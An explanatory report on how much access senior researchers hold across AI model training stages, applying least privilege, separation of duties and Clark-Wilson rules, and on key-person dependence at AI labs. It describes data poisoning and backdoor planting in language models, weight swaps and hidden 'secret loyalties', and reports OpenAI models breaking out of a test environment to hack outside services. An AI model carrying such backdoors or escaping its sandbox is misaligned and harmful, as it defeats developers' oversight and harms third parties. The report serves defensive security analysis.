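# Senior AI Researchers with Access to Every Stage of Model Development

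## What does access to every stage of model training mean, and why do security rules advise against it?

A large AI model, such as one behind a chatbot or coding assistant, consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that a company adjusts by training until the model gives useful output. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training shapes how it behaves, and in deployment the company puts the finished model into use. A company can give each stage to a different team, but research leads and founders often hold privileged access at all three, meaning permission to do more on a system than ordinary work requires. One such person may be able to change a model, approve the change and judge the result. Auditors and computer security specialists advised against this kind of arrangement decades before companies began training chatbots.

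### From data to release

A company building a new model starts by collecting text and code, much of it from the public web, and filtering out spam and harmful material. Anyone who can add to this collection or edit the filters can change what the model learns from. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a case in which an outsider did this without any access. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get around the model's safety guardrails. An outsider can only hope that planted text survives the filters, but an employee who can read the filters can write text that passes them.

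The next stage is the training run, in which a program feeds the data to the model in batches, measures the error in the model's predictions (the loss), and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Whoever controls this training code can change the order of the data, the size of the adjustments or what the program measures. The program also saves copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which anyone with write access to the storage can overwrite. Banerjee and Aarne think crude damage is easy to spot here, because adding random noise to the weights makes the loss jump away from its logged values. They worry more about a swap, where someone trains a doctored model elsewhere and replaces the real file with it. A company can detect a swap of a finished model by comparing the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with a stored reference. During training the weights change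 at every step, so there is no fixed reference.

A freshly pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training teaches it to do both, partly with sample answers to imitate and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal scores them. The scores may come from human raters, from a second model that imitates the raters, or from automatic tests such as whether code runs. If someone changes the scoring, training pushes the model towards different behaviour without anyone editing its weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne point out that most post-training data is private, so tampering with it usually requires an insider. They also think companies probably vet this data less closely than web data, but they give no measurements.

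Staff run evaluations during training, and especially at the end, to test what the model can do and whether it does things it should not. Someone can edit the questions, the grading program and the pass mark, and someone chooses which checkpoint to test. A person or a committee then decides whether to release the model. After release, the company can still change the model's behaviour without any training by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each user's conversation. A malicious system prompt could contain the phrase that sets off a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that training has tied to a trigger.

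### Reading, writing, approving and granting

"Access" to a stage can mean permission to read, write or approve. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguished the first two. A researcher who can read the reward data can study and copy it, while one who can write to it can change what the model becomes. Approval is often a step in a process rather than a file setting, and the change or release waits until the approver agrees.

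Access also includes permission to grant access, to other people or to oneself. The US standards agency NIST treats this as a separate power. Its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, covers passing on one's privileges and changing the rules that govern access. This permission is easy to miss. The head of research might not be on the list of people who may write to the checkpoint store, but if they can edit the list, they can add themselves in about a minute. The same is true of anyone who can change who may edit the list, and so on upwards.

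Access to every stage is a fairly mild concern when a research lead can read everything but write to very little. It becomes worrying when the lead has write access at several stages and can also approve changes or grant access.

### Why integrity matters more than secrecy here

Information security distinguishes confidentiality from integrity. GAO, Congress's audit agency, defines both in *Federal Internal Control Standards*, its rulebook for federal managers. Confidentiality means keeping to the authorised limits on who may see information, and integrity means guarding against its improper modification or destruction. Stealing a model violates its confidentiality, and secretly altering it violates its integrity.

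Access to every stage helps someone hide a change in a model more than it helps someone steal the model. A thief only needs to read one file, the final weights, so further access adds little. Making a hidden change is harder, because the change has to get into the data or the code, survive later training, pass the evaluations and go out with the release. Another person might notice it at any of those points, unless whoever made the change controls all of them.

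A hidden change can also be very small. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic planted backdoors with just 250 malicious documents, in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). At about 1,150 tokens (word fragments) each, those documents come to roughly 287,000 tokens. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a filter that removes 99.9% of the malicious text would force an attacker to supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. The exact figure is uncertain because the calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model with 5 trillion parameters, hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment. An insider who can add documents after the filter has run would need only the original 250.

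A company also can't count on finding the change later. A reviewer can read the code of ordinary software, but a model's behaviour is spread through its weights. In one attack that Banerjee and Aarne discuss, an AI judge failed to pick out the poisoned samples even with information about how the attack worked and what the planted behaviour looked like. Banerjee and Aarne most fear a secret loyalty, which is a disposition, hidden from the developer, to advance one party's interests. If later inspection is this weak, security depends heavily on who can make the change.

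### Two rules from before AI

The first rule is least privilege, a design principle put forward by Saltzer and Schroeder, under which every user and program should have only the privileges needed for the job. Their main reason was to limit accidents, since a mistake can only damage what the person making it can access. NIST adds that organisations should review privileges periodically, because people's tasks change and they keep permissions they no longer need. For example, a researcher fixing the reward code this week needs write access to that code, but not to last month's checkpoints.

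Limiting people to the access their job needs may not restrict a research lead much, because improving the whole model may require access to nearly every stage. Just-in-time access, which expires after a stated task, helps somewhat, but the same person may still pass through every stage over a year.

Separation of duties deals with this more directly by splitting a sensitive task so that no one person can both carry it out and approve or conceal it. Saltzer and Schroeder had described a related technical mechanism, a lock that needs two keys, like the one on a bank's safe-deposit box. The fuller version came from accounting. In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that military security, with its graded levels of secrecy, did not meet businesses' need to know that their records are correct. Four professional and government bodies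 sponsored a three-day workshop that October in response to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

In the Clark-Wilson model, people can change protected data only by running approved procedures, and the system keeps a list of which person may run which procedure on which data. Course notes from UC Davis (2026) summarize the rules. Someone must certify that the list separates duties. Every procedure must record enough in an append-only log for a reader to reconstruct what it did. Outside input, such as keyboard entry, must go through a procedure that either turns it into valid data or rejects it. No one who can certify a procedure may run it.

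That last rule applies most directly to research leads. Certifying a procedure means vouching that it does only what it should. Someone who both certifies and runs a procedure can approve one with a flaw and then exploit the flaw. In model training, web pages are the outside input and the data filter is the procedure. A research lead who designs the filter, certifies it and then runs it on the data for the next model breaks the rule. This can go wrong even without bad intentions, because if the lead has overlooked something in the design, nobody else is in a position to notice.

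Read strictly, the rule fixes people in their roles, which suits a research group badly. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, objected that real businesses separate duties dynamically, so that what a person may do depends on what they have already done. They examined a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions and found that it failed the Clark-Wilson rules, even though they judged its integrity policy sensible. Under a dynamic rule, a senior researcher could propose one data change and approve a colleague's, as long as nobody approves their own change.

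### One change, five duties

Suppose a research lead wants a model to answer medical questions better. The lead proposes adding 40,000 sample answers to the post-training data, runs the training job, writes the entry in the change record, evaluates the new checkpoint and approves it for release. None of this is malicious, and in a small team it might be two weeks of normal work.

ISACA, a professional association for people who audit computer systems, addresses this in *Implementing Segregation of Duties*. Its general test is that no employee or group should be able both to commit and to conceal errors or fraud in the normal course of work. The duties to keep apart are authorisation, custody of the asset, recording and, in a later version, verification. ISACA had money and accounts in mind, so applying the list to a model takes some judgement. Running the job is closest to custody, since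 whoever runs it has the weights. Evaluation is verification, and release approval is authorisation. Proposing is not on the list, so the rows that include it rely on the general test.

| Duties in one person's hands | Conflict? | Error that could escape | Abuse that could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose and run | Weak, if someone else approves | A flawed batch enters training before anyone else has read it | The lead runs a different batch from the one in the proposal |
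| Propose and record | Weak, if someone else can check the data | The record repeats the lead's own mistake about what the data contains | The record gives a harmless reason for a harmful change |
| Propose and evaluate | Yes | The sample answers overlap with the test questions, so the score rises for the wrong reason | The lead picks tests that never touch the planted behaviour |
| Propose and approve | Yes | Nobody else asks whether the change is worth its risks | A change that serves only the lead goes through |
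| Run and record | Yes | A manual fix in the middle of the run never reaches the record | The lead leaves an extra batch out of the record |
| Run and evaluate | Yes | The lead tests the wrong checkpoint by mistake | The lead tests a clean checkpoint and keeps the altered one for release |
| Run and approve | Yes | A faulty run goes out because the person who spent weeks on it wants it to work | The lead swaps the weights and approves the swap |
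| Record and evaluate | Yes | The lead drops a failed test as noise | The lead deletes a bad result |
| Record and approve | Yes | Nobody notices at release that a test is missing | The lead enters a check that never took place |
| Evaluate and approve | Yes | The lead explains away a low score | The lead lowers the pass mark until the model passes |

The lead can keep proposing and running while the system writes the record automatically, a colleague evaluates and a third person approves. This leaves the lead with most of the hands-on research and one of the two weak pairs. It also fits GAO's suggestion to separate the design, testing and implementation of new systems so that no individual controls all the critical stages. Giving only the final approval to somebody else is less effective. It breaks up four of the ten pairs, but the lead still runs, records and evaluates, so the approver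 sees only what the lead chooses to show.

Even then, NIST says the people who administer access should not also administer the audit records, or the automatic log protects very little. It also says organisations should review permissions across all their systems together, because one person's permissions in the data store, the training cluster and the evaluation tool may each look modest. If the lead can also grant permissions, the lead can end the separation of duties at any time. People can also get around it by colluding, which is why GAO concedes that separation cannot absolutely prevent managers from overriding controls.

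Some teams cannot divide the work, because they have too few staff or for other reasons. In those cases, GAO tells managers to design alternative controls, which security specialists usually call compensating controls. For example, the medical-answers lead might keep doing all five jobs while someone outside the team reads the log of the run the next day and repeats the evaluation on the exact file that was released. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly treated a violation of their own principles as a sign of possible trouble that calls for careful review, not as something to forbid outright.

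But compensating controls mostly work after the fact, which is less effective for AI models than for financial accounts. An auditor can check doubtful accounts by adding up the figures again, while a reviewer with doubts about a model can only read the log and run tests, which may never include the input that triggers the hidden behavior.

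## Who holds such access at AI companies, and why is it granted?

AI companies rarely publish who can change what on their training systems. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) tried to describe in *AI Behind Closed Doors* how developers use their own models internally, and acknowledged a "significant information gap" about how developers organise that use. The best public substitute is the contributor list at the end of a technical report, since some developers sort the names by the stage people worked on.

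### Who works across stages

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an early and unusually detailed list of contributors, with 68 people under pretraining, 71 under reinforcement learning and alignment (roughly, post-training) and 68 under deployment. Eighteen people appear under the first two headings, and only Greg Brockman and Lilian Weng appear under all three. Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the pretraining infrastructure, wrote core infrastructure for reinforcement learning and worked on the interface that outside developers use to access the model. Eleven of the 18 also appear under evaluation, so they helped to measure a model they had worked on at two stages.

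Two newer reports allow a similar count. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a family of open models, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes six more.

| Model | Pretraining | Post-training | Deployment | Pretraining and post-training | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 68 | 71 | 68 | 18 | 2 |
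| Nemotron 3 (December 2025) | 71 | 73 | 10 | 28 | 0 |
| K2-Horizon (November 2026) | 30 | 47 | 13 | 12 | 2 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The table leaves out NVIDIA's separate headings for software, inference (running the finished model) and evaluation, which may be why nobody on NVIDIA's list appears at all three stages. One NVIDIA researcher, Kezhi Kong, is under six headings, from pretraining data to post-training software. On the K2-Horizon list, Zhengzhong Liu is also under six, including evaluation, leadership and the data for both main stages. Liu is not one of the two people in the last column because Liu is not listed under "inference and integration", the nearest equivalent to deployment.

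Most of the people who cross from pretraining to post-training work on data. Of the 18 on the GPT-4 list, 15 are under the heading for pretraining data, as are all 28 at NVIDIA and 9 of the 12 on K2-Horizon. Much of the skill of filtering and writing training text carries over from one stage to the next, which would explain the pattern. Data specialists therefore deserve attention along with founders and research chiefs. They may handle the text at both stages, and the experiment with 250 planted documents showed that a backdoor needs very little text.

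In small teams, one person can work on nearly every stage of a model's development. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 people and nine kinds of work, and Yuliang Liu appears under seven, including training, data analysis and evaluation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Monson, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) credits Andreas Madsen with writing the framework for training the model across many machines, leading its post-training, helping to design the engine that serves it to users, and fixing errors "across the training and evaluation stack".

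Many contributor lists can't be used to count the people who worked on several stages. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Knutsen, Prutianova and colleagues, 2026) sorts Google's contributors mostly by rank, from core contributors to sponsors. *Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026), published four months after the list by stage, puts all its names in a single alphabetical list. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each core contributor one label, such as pretraining or deployment, so anyone who worked on several stages would appear under only one.

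Even the best list records contributions but not permissions. Someone who wrote one data filter early in a project is listed, though they may have lost access a week later. A system administrator who did no research may be able to overwrite every checkpoint and not be listed at all. Seniority is also a weak guide to access. Sam Altman, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever were OpenAI's chief executive, chief technology officer and chief scientist when GPT-4 came out, but its list names them only under "additional contributions", with no stage. They may have had access to everything or to very little. Judging by the lists, some people at most developers probably work on several stages, but the lists don't show whether any of them could change a model without a colleague's agreement.

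### Tracing faults back through the stages

Researchers have a good technical argument for broad access because a fault often shows up at a different stage from the one that caused it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) documents an example. The developers of a model called Soofi S trained it partly on paraphrased questions from 25 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They meant to use only the parts that each benchmark sets aside for training. But GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, has no such part, and its publishers had released the whole test under the default label "train". The program that built the dataset relied on that label, so the model trained on English and German paraphrases of the test questions.

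The developers tracked benchmark scores during training and saw nothing odd. The score on GPQA's hardest subset rose from 32.3 to 43.4, but gradually, and a coding benchmark whose questions had not leaked into the training data gained 18.3 points over the same period. Shortly after the release, outsiders read the published dataset and found the GPQA questions in it. The developers then checked the rest and found the same mistake with three other benchmarks.

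An evaluation team that could see only scores would probably have missed this fault too, which is a strong reason to give people read access across stages. The example does much less to justify write access, because the outsiders who found the fault could not change the developers' systems. The repair was a correction to the data pipeline, which the people already responsible for it could make.

The same developers also had a problem with their tests. Soofi S at first scored 9.8 on a set of maths problems because the testing program cut off its answers before they reached a result. When the developers removed one stopping rule and raised the length limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the score rose to 79.4. The correction was honest, and they re-tested every model in their comparison the same way. But changing two settings moved the score by about 70 points, which is a good reason not to let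 whoever trained a model edit its tests alone.

Research leads also say they need to compare results across stages, and the K2-Horizon work shows why. Between pretraining and post-training, the team added a middle stage with more carefully chosen data. Early in this stage, one of the smaller models lost about 28 percentage points on a general knowledge benchmark and 15 on a maths one, though its training loss did not spike. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. Someone watching only the loss would have missed the drop, while judging the run by that one checkpoint might have led the team to abandon it even though it was healthy. For the largest model, the team also changed its testing method between pretraining and the middle stage, so a lead who didn't know this could mistake the effect of the new method for an improvement in the model.

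Sometimes the comparison leads to a change. When the team applied its reinforcement learning recipe for maths to a late checkpoint of its smallest model, the training went wrong, so the team alternated between maths and coding instead. Read access is not enough to find this out, because somebody has to train the model. But a researcher who can read the original checkpoint and write to a private copy can run the experiment without being able to alter the version that the company will release. Putting the winning recipe into the main model is a separate step that a colleague can approve.

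### Repairing runs that break

The other technical argument for such access is urgency. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips, called GPUs, working in step for weeks, and one faulty GPU can stop them all. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 466 interruptions over 54 days of pretraining. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of those 419. Larger jobs fail more often. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta figures showing that the average time before a failure was 7.9 hours with 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours with 16,000.

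*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives later figures from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Over three months on 9,600 GPUs, ByteDance's recovery system kept training productive 97% of the time. In the same period it detected 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones. Those counts probably cover many jobs, because a single job with an explicit failure every three or four minutes would be unlikely to stay productive 97% of the time.

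A few years ago, a person usually had to deal with these interruptions. The GPT-4 list has 24 names under the heading "Training run babysitting", including Brockman's. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers usually restarted interrupted jobs by hand because the software could not recover by itself. The developers of a family of Spanish models also had to resubmit their job manually after every error, according to their *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), though they noted that the cluster's scheduling software could have done some of this for them.

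By 2026 the K2-Horizon team had automated most of this work. Every 30 minutes, a program checks the recent losses. If ten steps in a row stay above a set level and at least one is well above it, the program restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble began. A more sensitive test only sends an alert. Engineers step in when restarting doesn't help. This happened late in the first phase of training the largest model, when the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The run restarted from step 199,500 and kept failing in almost the same place until it was restarted from step 196,000. Soon afterwards it got stuck again and restarted more than 40 times from one checkpoint before going back to an earlier one solved the problem. The team deliberately allows such loops so that repeated failures alert an engineer to a suspect checkpoint.

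Pretraining that model required 40 of these longer jumps backwards, and few repairs are more urgent. Yet an engineer can make them without permission to edit the data, training code or weights, by choosing a checkpoint the run has already saved and restarting from it. Choosing the checkpoint gives the engineer some influence over the final model, but much less than being able to add a batch of data would. In Clark-Wilson terms, restarting can be an approved procedure that the engineer on call may run but not rewrite. The K2-Horizon team makes a similar distinction, using "intervention" only for deliberate human changes to a run's configuration, data or code.

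Some faults do require new code. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) attributes 56% of the software failures in NVIDIA's reinforcement learning runs to the part of the system that generates the model's answers, and 36% to the tools and isolated test environments that the model uses. Engineers aligned mismatched software versions, added health checks and changed how the job starts up. They cut one start-up phase from 38.8 minutes to 0.4 by storing compiled code for reuse. NVIDIA describes this as a sustained effort, so much of it could presumably wait for a colleague's review. Most of the repairs it describes also concern the infrastructure around training and do not require changes to the training data or the rewards.

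Permission to change that machinery is still powerful, because the code runs inside the training job. Sharing code across stages can make it more powerful. The K2-Horizon team uses one codebase, xLLM, for pretraining, later training, evaluation, and converting checkpoints for use. Sharing code saves effort and probably prevents errors when a model passes from one stage to the next. But an engineer who can change xLLM without review can affect several stages, even if their job title refers to only one.

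Staff can also respond quickly by stopping the run. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. The following month, OpenAI announced new monitoring tools meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour in training or testing. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that staff must then pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules deal with dangerous behaviour rather than broken hardware. Pausing is expensive because the GPUs sit idle, but permission to pause a run is much safer to grant overnight than permission to change one.

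### Speed, rank and recruitment

The remaining reasons are organisational, and the evidence for them is thinner. One is that small teams with few handovers work faster. French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, said a team there launched the coding product Codex in seven weeks, according to Gizmodo. French-Owen also recalled working until 11 or midnight most nights and on most weekends, so it's hard to tell how much of the speed came from how the team was organised.

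Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on protecting AI companies against attacks by states, has made a broader version of this argument. Thiergart (2025) said in a talk, *Security*, that the extreme compartmentalisation of US government programmes "would incur prohibitive productivity costs" in the AI industry. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and it concerns dividing up information, which hampers researchers more than asking a colleague to approve a change. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of similar AI teams with divided and undivided access.

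Very small teams need one person to have write access at several stages. If one engineer built the training framework and also leads post-training, as Madsen did, separating the two jobs means hiring someone or taking a colleague off other work. Large companies have less justification, because with about 70 people at each stage, as on the GPT-4 list, they have enough staff for someone else to run or approve a given change, unless only a few of them understand it.

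Access also tends to go with authority. Three of the 18 people listed under both pretraining and post-training on the GPT-4 list (Brockman, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba) were co-founders of OpenAI. They were also working researchers and engineers, so rank may not be the only reason they appear under both. A research chief who decides which data to use or which model to release must see results from every stage and perhaps give formal approval, but neither requires being able to edit the data or overwrite a checkpoint personally. A founder who did hands-on work in the early days may keep the permissions from that time, and few employees would want to ask for them back, whatever the founder's formal powers over the company.

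One argument for granting such access is that the best researchers can choose their employer and will prefer one that shows them everything. This is plausible, but there is little public evidence for or against it. Thiergart said that some technical staff may be impossible to replace, and that none of the leading engineers want to move to the desert to work beside the data centres. So what staff will tolerate limits what security teams can ask for. A researcher choosing a job probably cares a lot about seeing results and having enough computing power for experiments, but seems less likely to turn down an offer because a colleague would have to approve changes to the released model.

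### The secrecy that companies already practise

OpenAI keeps some secrets from its own staff, so not every researcher needs to see everything. In July 2025 the *Financial Times*, relying on unnamed people close to the company, reported that OpenAI had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff. The changes sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that January, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, adds that a policy called "information tenting" let only some employees see sensitive algorithms and limited discussion of projects in shared spaces. Both articles draw on the same newspaper report, so they count as one source. According to French-Owen's separate, first-hand account, as reported by Gizmodo, OpenAI divided information among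 Slack workspaces (separate areas of its messaging system) with layers of permissions.

These rules weaken the claim that AI research needs unlimited read access, because OpenAI continued to release leading models with them in place. Nobody outside the company knows how much faster it might have worked without them. They are weaker evidence about the most senior people, since somebody has to combine the work of different tents. Practice also seems to have varied across the industry. Thiergart said in May 2025 that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' own laptops, and expected this to become rarer.

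The restrictions are also mostly meant to prevent theft, so they limit who may read an algorithm or hear about a project. None of the accounts mentions a rule about who may change training data or who must approve the change. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access to advanced models inside a company, based on what each person needs, but these tiers also mainly govern who may use a model.

Secrecy could make an unauthorised change harder to catch. The developers of Soofi S learned about their contaminated data because people outside the team could read it. If only five people can see a dataset and one of them alters it, only the other four could notice, and they may all report to that person.

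## How much do frontier AI teams depend on what a few people know?

A company that limits who may see a dataset or an algorithm also limits who can learn to work with it. If too few people learn, the company develops key-person dependence, meaning that work would stall or fail if one or a few of them left. A departing expert often can't prevent this by writing everything down for a successor, because part of the know-how is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and may be unable to write down fully.

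### Know-how that stays with people

The classic evidence is about lasers. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA laser, after keeping it secret for two years. The parts were fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how seven British laboratories learned to make one. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or someone had moved between that laboratory and theirs. Four of the 12 knowledge transfers Collins mapped involved a long-term move.

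The written accounts left out details that the writers did not know were important. Collins gave an example in a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire from it to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Experts could also pass on unnecessary requirements. One laboratory gave others the impression that they had to machine the electrodes very precisely, which one recipient found impossible, but an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which worked well.

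Nuclear weapons show the same thing on a larger scale, as Mackenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers had Stalin's full backing to copy it, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Much of that time went on producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so tacit knowledge explains only part of the delay. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American project. Perhaps each of them had seen too little of that huge project for the group to bring back all the knowledge Britain needed.

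MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take shortcuts might build a crude nuclear bomb fairly quickly. Tacit knowledge probably matters most to people trying to match the best existing work, which is what frontier AI companies do.

Training a model differs from building a laser in that much of the apparatus is code and settings, which a colleague can copy exactly. But the colleague may not be able to tell from the code why someone chose a setting, which alternatives failed, or whether a sudden drop in a test score is a reason to stop. The K2-Horizon model's scores fell but soon recovered, and an engineer who had seen such a drop before would have known to wait.

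Other AI knowledge is easy to pass on. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, describes the ideas behind better AI systems as often compact and easy to transfer. Someone can pick one up from a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which would explain why an OpenAI engineer might hide a recorder in a meeting room, as an October 2026 charge alleges. An idea that fits into one sentence is at risk of theft, but a team depends little on the person who had it, since colleagues can learn it just as easily. Teams come to depend on the people who have been through the months of trial and error needed to make the idea work in a large training run.

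### Measuring the loss

It's hard to measure what an expert is worth by watching what happens when they leave, because people often leave when the work is going badly. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) avoids this problem by studying 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. It follows the medical school faculty who had written papers with them, a total of 5,267 pairs of star and collaborator, and compares each collaborator with a similar scientist whose eminent co-author had not died.

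After a star scientist died, their collaborators' output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. (The measure gives more weight to papers in more-cited journals.) Output fell by 12.2% among the quarter of collaborators whose topics were closest to the star's. Regular co-authors did only slightly worse than occasional ones, and working at the same institution made no clear difference. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas more than a particular set of skills.

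The fall of 5 to 8% seems modest for the loss of someone so eminent, perhaps because these collaborators were established scientists with projects of their own. The study did not cover the students and junior researchers in the star's own laboratory, who would be a closer match for an AI training team and may have suffered much more.

Fields seem to recover from a star scientist's death better than the star's collaborators do. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after a star died, collaborators published less in the star's field, while other scientists published more. The increase averaged 8%, according to a summary by SIOE, a society of economists, and many of the new authors had not worked in the field before. They may have stayed out because they were reluctant to challenge its leader. An AI company may not benefit from this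 kind of recovery, since the outsiders who take up a departed researcher's work may be at a competitor. The finding also suggests that a dominant expert can discourage colleagues from trying things while still at the company.

Software engineers have a cruder measure, the truck factor, which is the number of developers who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before a project stalled. Avelino, Passos and colleagues estimated it for 133 popular GitHub projects in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016). They identified each file's main authors from its history, then removed the developer with the most files, then the next, until more than half the files had no main author left. For 65% of the projects, removing one or two people was enough. In a 2019 study of 1,932 projects, Avelino and other colleagues found that 16% had at some point lost all of these crucial developers,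 and that 41% of those projects survived.

The same count is easy to do for an imaginary training team of five.

| Part of the system | Who can repair it |
|---|---|
| Data filter | Ana, Ben |
| Training code | Ana |
| Automatic restarts | Ana, Chen |
| Reward code | Ben |
| Evaluation tests | Chen, Dina |
| Code that serves the model to users | Emil |

If Ana and Ben leave, nobody can repair the data filter, the training code or the reward code. Those are exactly half of the six parts, and no other pair's departure would affect more. If Chen leaves too, nobody can repair the restart program either, which brings the total to four. Since that is more than half, the truck factor of this five-person team is three. The team is still vulnerable to losing one person, because if Ana alone leaves, nobody can repair the training code, which every training run needs. Ana could remove this weakness,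 the team's worst, by teaching Ben the training code, but the truck factor would still be three. A company would therefore learn more from listing the parts that only one person can repair than from calculating a truck factor.

### What AI companies disclose and pay

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks to their business, and they routinely include the loss of key staff. These statements are weak evidence of dependence, because lawyers include them partly to protect the company if investors later sue. In its 2004 filing, Google named its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, as critical to its management and technology. Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs in 2019, and Google kept growing. Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports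 that the company's risk factors include the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Damage to a chief executive's reputation could drive away customers and recruits even if he couldn't repair any of the company's systems.

Pay is better evidence, because offers cost money. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a small number of people in leadership roles had received offers that large, and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. Both men had reasons to present the story in their own company's favor, but they agreed that Meta thought a few people were worth enormous sums. Meta may have valued these hires partly because a rival would lose them.

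Money doesn't keep everyone. One Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026 with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", as reported in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*

### After leading researchers leave

OpenAI has lost important people several times and has kept releasing leading models. Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic left after the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and OpenAI still released ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. The GPT-4 contributor list places two people at all three stages, Greg Brockman and Lilian Weng. Brockman took leave from August to November 2024, and Weng left that November. John Schulman, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati also left that year. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, while Brockman was away. It released GPT-5 in August 2025, soon after several of its researchers had gone to Meta.

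The paper introducing Meta's first Llama model had 14 authors. In May 2025 *Business Insider* reported that only three of them still worked at Meta. Some of the others had founded Mistral, a French competitor. Meta kept releasing new versions of Llama, but Llama 4 disappointed many developers that April, and Meta's expensive hiring followed within months. The departures may have contributed to this, though Meta had also changed much else in the meantime.

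We can't tell from either record what the companies would have released if everyone had stayed. A model that comes out in September may depend on work that a researcher finished before leaving in May. In the 2008 study of star scientists, the fall in output became statistically significant only three or four years after a star's death. AI research moves faster, but a few months of normal releases is still weak evidence that nothing was lost.

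Groups may also matter more than individuals. Contrary Research quotes Amodei as saying of the people who left OpenAI with him that "we really trusted each other and wanted to work together". People who leave together take shared habits and experience that none of them could take alone. By 2026 their company had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. OpenAI recovered in that it kept building leading models, but the departures also created its strongest competitor.

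### Do better algorithms make a few people more valuable?

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in what models can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods stood still would need twice as much computing power as a rival whose methods kept improving after eight months, and eight times as much after two years. If two or three people were responsible for most of the improvements, losing them could slow a company's progress more than losing a data centre.

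But Kaplan's claim is about where the gains came from, not how many people produced them. The contributor lists for GPT-4 and Nemotron 3 are long, but we can't tell from them whether five people had most of the good ideas. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. Someone who leaves for a company with few chips may therefore be slow to find the next improvement. If methods improve this quickly, they also go out of date quickly, so a researcher whose secrets are very valuable this year may have little to offer in two years without new ideas.

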